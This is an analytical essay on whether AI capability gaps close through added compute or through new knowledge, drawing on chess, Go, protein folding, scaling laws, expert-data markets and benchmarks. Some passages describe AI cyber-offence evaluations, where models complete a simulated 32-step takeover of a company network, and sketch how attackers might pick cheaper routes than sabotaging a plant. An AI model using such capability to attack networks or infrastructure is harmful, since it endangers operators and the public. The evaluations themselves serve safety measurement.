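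Another study that von Hippel describes shows why sending all the documents may not help. He and a colleague, Marcie Tyre, examined 27 breakdowns of machines that assembled circuit boards. Engineers travelled between the factory and the development laboratory about twice per breakdown on average, and up to seven times. Each fact they needed would have been easy to send. But nobody could tell which facts were needed in the laboratory until someone had experimented in the factory, so avoiding the trips would have meant moving almost the entire factory environment to the laboratory. An AI system in a data centre has the same problem if it depends on people sending it the relevant documents.

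Repeated trials also take calendar time. One Danish bakery needed five versions and three months to develop a frozen cake for a British supermarket chain, because only British customers could say whether it suited the occasion. With more money, the bakery could have sent more versions at once, but it could not have known what to change before the customers tasted one. In the equation T = t₀ + N/r, both N and r are hard to know before the work begins.

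A rich enough buyer can often close a knowledge gap by hiring the experts, building a copy of the plant and letting people practise on it. But the experts have to be willing, and their new colleagues need enough skill to learn from them. Von Hippel cites research showing that a firm's ability to use outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows. AI could help with this, since a model with a broad knowledge of engineering would make information easier for the recipient to use. It would help less with the experts, who may be unwilling to share what they know or unaware of which parts matter. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, writing on nuclear weapons, and Andrea and Mauro Gilli, writing on advanced military technology, examine how far a state's money can overcome these obstacles.

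The fourth premise can hold even if the knowledge is within reach. Von Hippel suggests that people tend to choose problems for which they can get the information cheaply, and attackers may do the same. Suppose that stopping a plant is worth 10 units to an attacker, that learning to sabotage its machinery costs 6, and that locking up the office computers until the managers shut the plant down costs 1. Sabotage would be profitable, leaving 4 units, but the office attack leaves 9, so the attacker never learns how the machinery works.

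This kind of gap could close abruptly. If better office security raised the effort needed for the easy attack from 1 to 7, sabotage would take less effort and the attacker would have a reason to start studying the plant. The timing would depend on the defenders as well as the attacker. The security companies Kaspersky and Dragos have published assessments of which routes attackers take in practice.

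### Four questions that divide the views

No single experiment could decide between these views, because they disagree at several points and may each be right about different gaps. If more compute can replace the missing knowledge, it matters much less whether anyone pays for it. If it cannot, everything depends on whether somebody pays and whether the payment works, and even then the date may be impossible to predict. So the disagreement comes down to four questions:

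1. **Does compute substitute for knowledge?** Sutton's history suggests that it often does, and Forethought expects better algorithms to reduce the number of examples a system needs. Reed expects little improvement where no examples exist. To test this, researchers have to keep the available knowledge fixed while they add compute, or check whether newer models need fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar job.

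2. **Do attackers pay?** It is not enough to show that a capability would be worth more to attackers than it costs, since they may have a cheaper way to get the same result. The informative cases are attackers who had easier options and still spent time and money learning how a particular plant or type of equipment works.

3. **Does payment buy working know-how?** A buyer can own the blueprints, the equipment and the expert's time and still be unable to do what the expert does. The best evidence comes from rivals who had plenty of money and good information, and in particular from how often they succeeded, how long they took and how much help they needed from people who already had the skill.

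4. **Is the date predictable?** Transformer found that the two sides in the debate over data argue more about when than about whether. Optimists think the world could begin to change within months of AI taking over its own research, while sceptics speak of five years, 20 or more. A gap could be certain to close and still give no useful warning. To find out whether forecasters can do better, one has to look at predictions they made before earlier gaps closed, including predictions about gaps that are still open.

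## How earlier gaps of each kind closed

Past cases give some evidence on these four questions. Of the seven gaps in the table below, three look like shortages of compute and three like shortages of knowledge, and nobody outside the AI companies can label the last. Some labels are much more certain than others because researchers rarely ran controlled tests while a gap was closing. The times are approximate, measured from either the first serious attempt or the founding of the data source that mattered.

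| Gap | What was missing | What supplied it | Time taken | Label and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | Depth of search | Faster, specialised chips | 47 years (1950–1997) | Compute, fairly high |
| Beating the best Go players | Judgement of positions | Human games, later self-play | Nearly 50 years (late 1960s–2016) | Compute, moderate |
| Taking over a simulated company network | Long, sustained attempts | Bigger token budgets and newer models | About two years (to 2026) | Compute, high for only part of the gap |
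| Predicting the shapes of proteins | Measured examples and a way to learn from them | Biologists' published results, then a new algorithm | 49 years (1971–2020) | Knowledge, moderate |
| Everyday common sense | Facts too obvious to write in an encyclopedia | Web text and models big enough to absorb it | Nearly 40 years (from 1984) | Knowledge, low; probably mixed |
| Building a banker's financial model | Records of how the work proceeds | Paid experts | Not known to have closed | Knowledge, moderate |
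| Solving research-level mathematics problems | Unknown | Unknown | 14 months (2025–2026) | None |

### Chess, Go and a simulated network

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. The mathematician Claude Shannon described this design in 1950, and IBM's Deep Blue still used it when it beat Kasparov in May 1997. The main change in between was deeper search. Around 1980, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured the effect of depth by having versions of his program Belle play one another. All of them had the same chess knowledge, but some looked one ply (a move by one side) further ahead. An extra ply added roughly 200 rating points, enough to score about three points out of every four. Because the added strength came from search alone, it meets the definition of a compute gap.

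The last step to Deep Blue is harder to classify. Kasparov beat an earlier version in February 1996. Over the next 15 months IBM's engineers roughly doubled the machine's speed, to as many as 200 million positions a second, but they also designed a chip that recognised more features of a position, and grandmasters helped them tune it. Nobody tested the added speed and the added chess knowledge separately. Over the full four decades, Thompson's experiment and Sutton's history make it fairly safe to call the chess gap a compute gap.

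Search alone did not work in Go, because programs had no good way to tell who was winning in the middle of a game. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge positions from about 30 million examples from human games, improved by playing itself, and beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The missing judgement came first from human games, but *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) then showed that computation could have supplied it without them.

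Silver and colleagues' program, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules of Go and random play. At each turn, its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search of 1,600 simulations improved on those suggestions. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's move choices and predict the game's winner, which improved later searches. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. They also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day.

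This comparison is good evidence that human games were unnecessary once the method existed. But the method needs learning techniques that nobody had in 1997, as well as Go's exact rules, and P(C, K) holds the technique fixed. No plausible amount of computation would have closed the gap for the Go programs of the 1990s, so the compute label is less certain for Go than for chess.

The best measurements come from The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network that AISI built to test AI models. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and was still making progress when it reached the limit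 of 100 million tokens.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise could be luck. The later checkpoint was also the first to complete the industrial simulation Cooling Tower.

More tokens did not help every model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on The Last Ones and found three still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off after completing few steps. The later Mythos Preview checkpoint had also levelled off, but near the end of the attack. A bigger budget would probably not have taken Sonnet 4.5 that far. Mythos Preview got further because of its development, but Anthropic's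 public information does not show how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from new data.

The compute label therefore fits the progress each model makes as its budget grows, but not the difference between one model and the next. The standard is also modest, because the simulated network has no active defenders and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

### Proteins and common sense

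A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can measure the shape by, for example, firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, which may take months or years. Since 1971 they have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It started with seven shapes and had about 170,000 by the time DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on it. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered a competition whose organisers keep newly measured shapes secret until the predictions are in. For most of the proteins, its predictions were about as accurate as an experiment.

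Compute was probably not the main obstacle to predicting protein structures. AlphaFold 2 trained for a few weeks on 128 processor cores, which DeepMind described as modest by the standards of the time. The data would have been far harder to buy, since the archive's managers estimated that replacing a structure would cost around $100,000, or about $17 billion for all 170,000. DeepMind got the structures free because biologists had wanted them for their own research and journals required authors to share them.

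However, the date the gap closed did not depend only on the data. OpenFold, a public reconstruction of AlphaFold 2, came close to its full accuracy when retrained on a random sample of about 10,000 protein chains from the archive. The archive passed 10,000 structures around 2000, some 20 years before the gap closed. In the equation T = t₀ + N/r, t₀ is when an algorithm that could use the examples arrived, and many of the examples existed long before then. The early structures may have been less varied than a random sample of today's, and AlphaFold 2 also relies on databases of protein sequences that grew enormously over those 20 years. So the knowledge was necessary, but the delay after 2000 probably had more to do with the algorithm than with a shortage of structures.

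RNA is also a chain-like molecule that folds, but biologists have measured far fewer of its shapes, so it gives some idea of how protein prediction would have gone without the archive. In the competition's 2024 round, predictions for RNA were still poor unless somebody had already measured a similar structure. RNA may be a harder problem, but the contrast is a reason to keep classifying the protein gap as one caused by missing knowledge.

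Efforts to close the common-sense gap began with supplying the knowledge by hand. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter the facts that people take for granted, using a logical language a computer could reason with. He estimated early on that it would take about 350 person-years. After some 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of entries, Cyc had found some commercial uses but lacked anything like a child's general understanding of the world.

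Most of the progress came instead from language models trained on web text, which people had written for other purposes. In one test, a model has to work out what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big." *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 got 88% of these questions right without any worked examples, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the questions had appeared in the training text, but the score on the rest was less than three points lower.

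OpenAI had also trained smaller versions of GPT-3 on the same text. On a harder set of these questions, the smallest scored 52%, barely better than guessing, and the largest scored 70%, while people scored 94%. The difference between the models therefore came from model size and training compute. Under the definitions used here, the gap was by then at least partly compute-limited. In 1984 neither the text nor the compute existed, so "mixed" is probably the best label for the whole period. Cyc may also have struggled less because it lacked facts than because common sense is hard to express as logical rules.

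### The market for expert knowledge

AI developers paid almost nothing for the protein structures and little for the web text, but for professional work they increasingly have to pay people to produce the data. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) describes Project Mercury, in which OpenAI pays former investment bankers to build financial models in spreadsheets. Each contractor is expected to submit one model a week, for deals such as restructurings and stock-market flotations, along with written instructions for producing it. A reviewer asks for corrections before the work enters OpenAI's systems. If 100 contractors kept to this schedule, they would produce about 5,000 models a year.

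The bankers even follow their industry's conventions on margin widths and italic percentages, which help make a spreadsheet acceptable to a bank but which few people would bother to write down. The gap fits Forethought's description of a coverage shortage, so it is reasonable to call it a knowledge gap. The reports establish that OpenAI bought this knowledge, but OpenAI has published no comparison of its models with and without it, so they don't establish that the purchase closed the gap.

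Developers also buy training environments. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a website or a spreadsheet program, where a model attempts a task and an automatic grader scores the result. Training then makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people in the business and report that a single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. One supplier estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute to train on each task, so a badly made task can waste more money in compute than it cost to buy.

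The environments vary more in cost. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites at about $20,000 each. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the cost of a good copy of a complex product like the office messenger Slack at around $300,000.

A model learns nothing from an environment where it fails every time, because training works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3% before training starts. This limits how far practice can make up for missing knowledge. A model that knows too little to succeed even occasionally first needs demonstrations or an easier version of the task.

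The Information reported from financial documents that Mercor, the marketplace for expert work, took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that build large AI models. A Chinese account of the same documents, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), adds that Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue on to its contractors, or roughly $400 million in that half-year. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports that Handshake, a competitor, has reached nearly $1 billion a year. These sums include payments for grading models' answers as well as for demonstrations, so they don't measure how much new knowledge the models receive.

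The spending is very uneven across fields. Barber and Denain found demand concentrated in coding and in office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said that AI developers look for work that is both valuable and easy to measure. No public source lists what developers have bought in each occupation, but Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough idea of which occupations they can measure. It matches the questions in 29 public tests of AI agents to an official list of American jobs. It counts a task as covered if at least five questions match it, and an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks is.

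By this measure, the tests cover 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks. They cover 29 of 36 computing occupations and 33 of 48 in business and finance, but only 12 of 89 for health professionals and 9 of 62 in education. In the ten groups that do mostly manual or personal-service work, including factory production, repair, construction and transport, they cover 15 of 382 occupations. Tests also tend to cover occupations with larger total wages. For example, they cover many tasks that lawyers do and hardly any that legal secretaries or court clerks do, although AI could affect all three occupations to a similar degree.

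Mercor calls these results provisional because any incomplete list of tests understates coverage. It also sells tests and training data, so it benefits if customers believe that much remains to cover. Even so, better sampling is unlikely to reverse a difference as large as 29 of 36 versus 15 of 382.

Selling to individual companies might close some of the gaps. Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion in November 2026. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that AI agents need to know both how people do a task and how a particular company does it, and that they fail if either is missing. He wants companies to train openly available models on their own work, which would be a way of buying site-specific knowledge.

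### A gap that nobody outside can label

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro scored 13% later that year. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. It then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved.

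The last score is for a different set of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43 of the original 50. The revision cannot account for most of the rise. Even if an early model had answered all 19 affected problems correctly and received no credit for them, its true score would have been 38 points higher, and the total rise was more than 90.

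Leaked answers are another possible explanation, but earlier results show no sign that access to the solutions helped. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original set. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant, and cheating would have produced the opposite pattern. Astra may differ from GPT-5.4 Pro in this respect.

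There is evidence for both remaining explanations. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens on a sample of 12 FrontierMath problems, six models gained about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. Too little compute caused that part of the gap. But Epoch AI also lets models look up mathematical papers during the test, and in one case GPT-5.4 Pro found a shortcut to the answer in a 2011 preprint. The model gained that knowledge during the test, although it needed compute to find and apply it.

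Training is the larger unknown. Mathematics tasks are among the cheapest and most plentiful that developers can buy or make, according to Barber and Denain, and a developer can also train on the output of a competitor's model. OpenAI describes Astra's training only in general terms. It has not said how much mathematical data it added after GPT-5 Pro, or how well Astra would have done without it. The progress over those 14 months could have come from scale, purchased mathematical data or better algorithms, so FrontierMath doesn't prove that more compute closes gaps, or that paying for data does.

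### Where the missing knowledge came from

In the cases where knowledge clearly mattered, people had it or had published it before an AI developer needed it. Biologists measured proteins because they wanted to understand them, and people wrote web pages for one another. The bankers had learned to build financial models in their previous jobs. Forethought describes buying expert data as extracting knowledge already latent in the world, and that description also fits the use of free protein data and web pages.

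This helps explain why some knowledge gaps seem to close by themselves. When the data are already public, a better algorithm or a larger model closes the gap without anyone collecting data for the purpose. The AI developer's accounts do not include the cost of the data because somebody else paid it years earlier. For proteins, the public and charities had paid billions of dollars over half a century.

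Whether the next gap closes the same way depends on whether work in other fields leaves a usable record. Many industrial plants automatically log temperatures, pressures and valve positions, and a model could learn a great deal from those logs. But the logs belong to the operator, and they would not show why someone had intervened manually. If nobody recorded the reason, someone has to ask for it, and a developer will do so only if the answer is worth enough money. In finance it easily was, but it might not be at a municipal water plant.

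Nobody in these cases was trying to keep their knowledge from the buyer. Biologists deposited their structures willingly, and the bankers took the job. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how fast an attacker or a rival state could get the same kind of knowledge against the holders' wishes.

### The gaps that are missing from the list

A list of gaps that have closed makes closing look quicker and more certain than it is. Suppose there are 100 gaps, of which 50 have a 20% chance of closing in any given year and the other 50 have a 1% chance. After 20 years, about 58 will have closed, about 49 of them from the easy group. Most of the closed gaps will have lasted only a few years. But nearly all of the 42 still open will be from the hard group, and most of those will stay open for decades more.

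The choice of tests adds to this bias. Researchers prefer tests with answers that are easy to check, which also makes it easy to build training environments. For example, a computer can grade every answer in FrontierMath. The gaps researchers measure are therefore often the easiest to close. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage from the tests it examined. If a gap in one of those tasks stayed open for 30 years, histories of AI might not mention it.

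One measured gap, answering difficult medical questions, was still open in the first half of 2026. On HealthBench Hard, where doctors wrote the marking criteria, the median attempt in McFadyen and colleagues' experiments scored 38 out of 100. Raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only about 0.3 points. The newest model they tested on it was GPT-5.4, and later ones may do better. Another gap, predicting RNA shapes without a similar structure to work from, was open in 2024, despite the success with proteins.

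It is hard to put dates on other gaps. Company-specific office work is one, if Foody is right that agents still fail without the company's own knowledge. Running an ageing furnace or repairing a particular plant is probably another, but there are too few tests of such work to tell how large the gap is. A fair estimate of how long knowledge gaps last has to include these cases and count each as lasting longer than it has so far.

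## Can computation stand in for missing knowledge?

If enough computation could replace data, nobody would have to collect data about old furnaces or small offices. Researchers have measured how far computation can replace data in one task, predicting the next token of ordinary text. Running a furnace is a different task, but the measurements show what happens when a developer buys more compute without finding more data.

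### What a scaling law implies

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula, a "scaling law", to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and L is the average over all tokens.
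- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, even with perfect training.
- B/Dᵇ is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.
- A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast the terms shrink as N and D grow.

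The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The first row below applies them to a model with one billion parameters and one billion training tokens, and the other rows change one input at a time.

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 0.35 | 1.24 | 3.28 |
| 10 billion | 1 billion | 0.16 | 1.24 | 3.09 |
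| 1 billion | 10 billion | 0.35 | 0.65 | 2.69 |
| Unlimited | 1 billion | 0 | 1.24 | 2.93 |

Ten times more parameters lower the loss by about 0.19, and ten times more data lower it by about 0.59. At the starting loss of 3.28, the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose between 27 equally likely tokens. The extra parameters reduce that number to 22, and the extra data reduce it to 15. Both changes require the same training compute, which is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. In this example, a developer with ten times the compute can therefore lower the loss about three times as much by training on new text, if it is available, as by adding parameters.

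Adding parameters does not remove the data term. An infinitely large model trained on the same billion tokens would still have a loss of 2.93, which is higher than the small model's loss with ten billion tokens.

However, the three-to-one ratio depends on the starting point. One token per parameter is very little text, and a billion tokens is below the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. Their constants were also slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that the original paper had rounded its constants too much, and that its fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. With the new constants, the same two steps lower the loss by about 0.20 and 0.61.

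When a model already has plenty of text, using compute to make it larger can help as much as adding new text, although the data term still never reaches zero. Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Under the new constants, ten times more parameters would lower its predicted loss by about 0.045, and ten times more data would lower it by about 0.043.

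Earlier experiments found that larger models also need less text to reach the same loss, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as greater sample efficiency. By the original constants, a model with one billion parameters needs about 2.5 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.0. A model ten times larger needs 1.3 billion, and an infinitely large one would still need about 0.8 billion. This partly supports the view that general progress closes knowledge gaps, because scale alone reduces the number of examples a learner needs, though only down to a minimum. The formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) has a different form but also leaves a data term when the number of parameters is unlimited.

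Training a model on the same text again is a poor way to get below the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula assumes that the model sees each piece of text about once. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, reports that repeating the same data quickly becomes less useful.

This is an illustration from general text, not a law of skill in a particular field. D counts a token about football the same as a token about furnaces, so it doesn't measure data coverage. The loss is also an average, which hides individual facts almost completely. Suppose the one fact a water-treatment plant needs from a model is which valve the night shift closes. If one token in a billion depends on that fact, and the model has to guess between 1,000 equally likely answers, not knowing it adds about seven billionths to the loss. A developer could never see that in a scaling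 curve.

### What longer thinking can find out

Extra inference compute has a stricter limit. Without outside sources, a model cannot gain information by thinking, and Zhao and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from this. Let m be the number of equally likely answers, and let I be the information that the trained model holds about the correct one, on a scale where full knowledge is ln m. Then

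share of wrong answers ≥ 1 − (I + ln 2)/ln m.

A stranger's birthday has m = 365 possible values, and if the training data never mentioned it, I = 0. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 88%. The true rate is higher, since a guess is wrong 99.7% of the time. The token budget does not appear in the formula, so increasing it does not lower the 88% bound.

If I is large, the formula allows a low error rate, which the model may reach by thinking. For example, a model that knows the rules of arithmetic already has the information that determines the product of two long numbers and only has to work it out. Zhao and colleagues call such cases compute-limited and the others information-limited. They found a small compute-limited region even in factual recall. With a budget of 256 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 often ran out before finishing. Raising the budget to 1,024 improved its accuracy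 on short factual questions by more than six points, but doubling it to 2,048 added nothing.

Many practical questions fall between the two. A model can work out an unrecorded fact only if the fact has left traces that distinguish it from the alternatives. At the water-treatment plant, a model with the pump's logs and the weather records could work out that the pump fails only on freezing nights when a certain crew is working. It could then infer that somebody probably does something by hand in the cold. If the plant's diagrams show only one valve that would have this effect, the model can identify the valve. But if six valves would have the same effect, the model can't tell which one it is, however long it thinks, because the logs would look the same in each case.

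Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini questions that require hard-to-find information, first with a search tool and then without one. With search, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. (The model declined to answer the rest.) Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest, but its accuracy did not change and its share of wrong answers rose by more than ten percentage points. This is the clearest of the inference experiments because the model and questions stayed the same, and removing the search tool changed the limiting factor from compute to information.

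The additional wrong answers are a problem because a user who sees a long, confident analysis may think that a knowledge gap has closed when it hasn't. In one case, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was asked about an award and went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure" as it reasoned further and made up details that supported the date. On short factual questions, the wrong answer it eventually gave first appeared 46% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort.

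### When computation can produce the knowledge

The limit on thinking applies only while nothing new comes in. A system that can test its ideas against something outside itself can create knowledge that no training text contained. What it needs depends on the method:

| Method | What it can produce | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Examples of good play | Exact rules and a clear winner |
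| Attempts with a checker | Working programs, correct proofs | A test that rejects wrong answers |
| Simulation | Practice with rare or dangerous events | A model of the system that is accurate where it matters |
| Experiment | New facts about a real system | Access to the system and permission to disturb it |

AlphaGo Zero is the best-known example of self-play. For code and formal mathematics, a checker replaces the rules of the game. Forethought points out that constructing a hard problem and verifying the answer is easier than solving it, so AI developers can already produce better training data than human experts would write. These methods turn compute into knowledge at a rate that depends mainly on the price of chips, so in the fields where they work, a gap caused by missing knowledge becomes one caused by too little compute.

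Simulation is less reliable because it can only work out the consequences of what its builders put in. It may be very useful for this when engineers know how each pump behaves but not what happens if three fail together. But if the builders didn't know about the night shift's valve, the simulation will leave it out, however many nights are simulated. A model that practises in such a simulator could become very good at running the simulated plant, which differs from the real one.

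An experiment can uncover the valve, and compute can help design better experiments. Suppose the pump's failures have 1,000 equally likely causes, and the plant allows one test each night. If each test checks one cause, finding the right one takes about 500 nights on average. If the model can design tests that each rule out half of the remaining causes, ten nights are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The extra compute then saves more than a year of testing. But if each test has only two possible results, no amount of compute can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten nights.

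The equation T = t₀ + N/r describes the same limit, where N is the number of examples a job requires, not the number of parameters. Better planning reduces N, but r depends on how often the plant can be tested. Some plants could be tested far less than once a night, because a test may cut off the water supply or damage equipment. Two plants with the same gap and the same AI system could therefore close it at very different times.

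### Facts that appear only a few times

Most published knowledge appears in the training data but isn't common there. To see how frequency matters, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to thousands of trivia questions. They treated a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. This measure was rough. Of a sample of 300 such documents they read, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

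BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data had around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested for cause and effect. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, then retrained it from scratch without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original data. It hardly changed on questions that had only a few, because the first model had not learned those facts either.

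On questions about rare facts, those with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model. If that extrapolation were right, increasing model size would not be a practical way to close the gap.

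The estimate of 10¹⁸ parameters has not held up well as a forecast. Kandpal and colleagues fitted a line to models spanning less than three orders of magnitude in size, then extended it by nearly seven more. They also assumed the training methods of 2022. The results of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which tested different facts, suggest that recent models recall far more than the line predicts, even though no developer has trained a model with close to 10¹⁸ parameters.

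Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, review existing research and conclude that scaling has improved average performance, but models still fail on facts that are rare, specific to a field or culture, or tied to a certain time. They describe these failures as poorly characterised, which makes it hard to say how fast they are declining.

Collecting more text of the usual kind may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large collections, including Wikipedia and several samples of the web, and found that they mostly covered the same facts in the same proportions. The number of documents for each question was correlated between collections, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. Adding a second web collection therefore mainly adds text about facts that the first already covers well.

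Models miss rare facts partly because they are too small to store them, which more compute can fix. Roberts and colleagues had found that, for a given amount of compute, larger models did better on factual questions, while training on more text did more for code. But this difference might have come only from the proportions of factual text and code in their training data. To test this, they trained further sets of 16 models at their smallest compute budget, varying the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to 84%. Even with equal shares, the best model size was larger for factual questions than for code. The best size for factual questions also grew with the share of factual text, and it grew faster than for code.

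Scale thus affects knowledge and reasoning differently. A larger model can store more of its training text, so increasing model size is a reasonable remedy when the missing fact is in that text. Such gaps could close as a side effect of general progress, as some did in the past. The added capacity does not supply facts that were never in the text. Roberts and colleagues studied small models and used code as their only measure of reasoning, so the exact sizes they report should not be applied to today's largest models.

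Supplying the fact directly works much better than either. When Kandpal and colleagues put the right Wikipedia passage in the prompt, accuracy rose sharply, most for rare facts. Adding three passages found by an ordinary keyword search also helped at every level of rarity. The search tool did slightly worse on rare facts, so it only reduced the problem.

### A language from one book, and a subject left out

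The Kalamang language has virtually no presence on the web, so a model trained on web text has almost nothing to learn it from. *Cartridges* (2025) describes a test in which a model must translate between Kalamang and English using a grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences, all supplied in the prompt with no further training. Success would show that a general model can learn a new skill from very little data, which is close to what Forethought expects of future systems.

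*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tested which part of the book was useful by comparing prompts containing the whole book, only its explanations of grammar, or only its example sentences with their translations. In one sentence examined closely, the examples alone produced more accurate grammar than the explanations alone. In another, the whole book produced the worst translation. The examples alone gave the best version of "coconut leaves", but lost "one hundred" and "father's family".

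A few sentences are weak evidence, but they fit Polanyi's account of skill. The model learned more from examples of what speakers say than from the rules they follow. If that holds more widely, a record of a furnace operator's past adjustments might help a model more than the operating manual would.

The Kalamang test also shows how compute and knowledge can depend on each other. *Cartridges* uses one excerpt of about 50,000 tokens, containing the word list and a small part of the grammar, and a longer one of about 100,000. A model that can't process that much text at once gets little from the book. Years of growth in compute let models learn from the book in a single prompt, but they would have almost nothing to work on without the book, which exists because someone studied how Kalamang speakers talk.

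In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text about a sensitive area of biology. All the models trained on the same number of tokens. No published study comes closer to changing the available knowledge while holding training compute fixed.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about the missing subject, and about as well on unrelated questions. So training on half a trillion tokens of other text did not let them reconstruct what O'Brien and colleagues had removed. The gap also persisted through considerably more later training on the subject than earlier safeguards had withstood. But when the researchers gave the filtered models a document containing the answer, the models could use it, and most of the gap disappeared.

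This result closely fits the definition of a knowledge-limited gap, since adding knowledge closed the gap and general training did not. It is weaker evidence about the largest current models, which, unlike these small models, reason at length and might infer more of a missing subject from related ones. The test also measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what a laboratory worker knows. A laboratory trial with novices gives better evidence about the rest.

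### What tools and better learning change

These results count against one version of the view that general progress closes knowledge gaps. If general progress means only more computation on the same data, a missing fact usually stays missing. Few defenders of the view mean that. They argue that AI systems will have better ways to get information and will learn more from each piece.

Search is the strongest part of the reply because it already works. When a model can search, every improvement in its planning and reading lets it use more of the world's written knowledge, without anyone preparing that knowledge for it. A gap in published knowledge can therefore close as compute grows. But better search does not give the model access to the plant's private diagrams, or to facts that nobody has written down.

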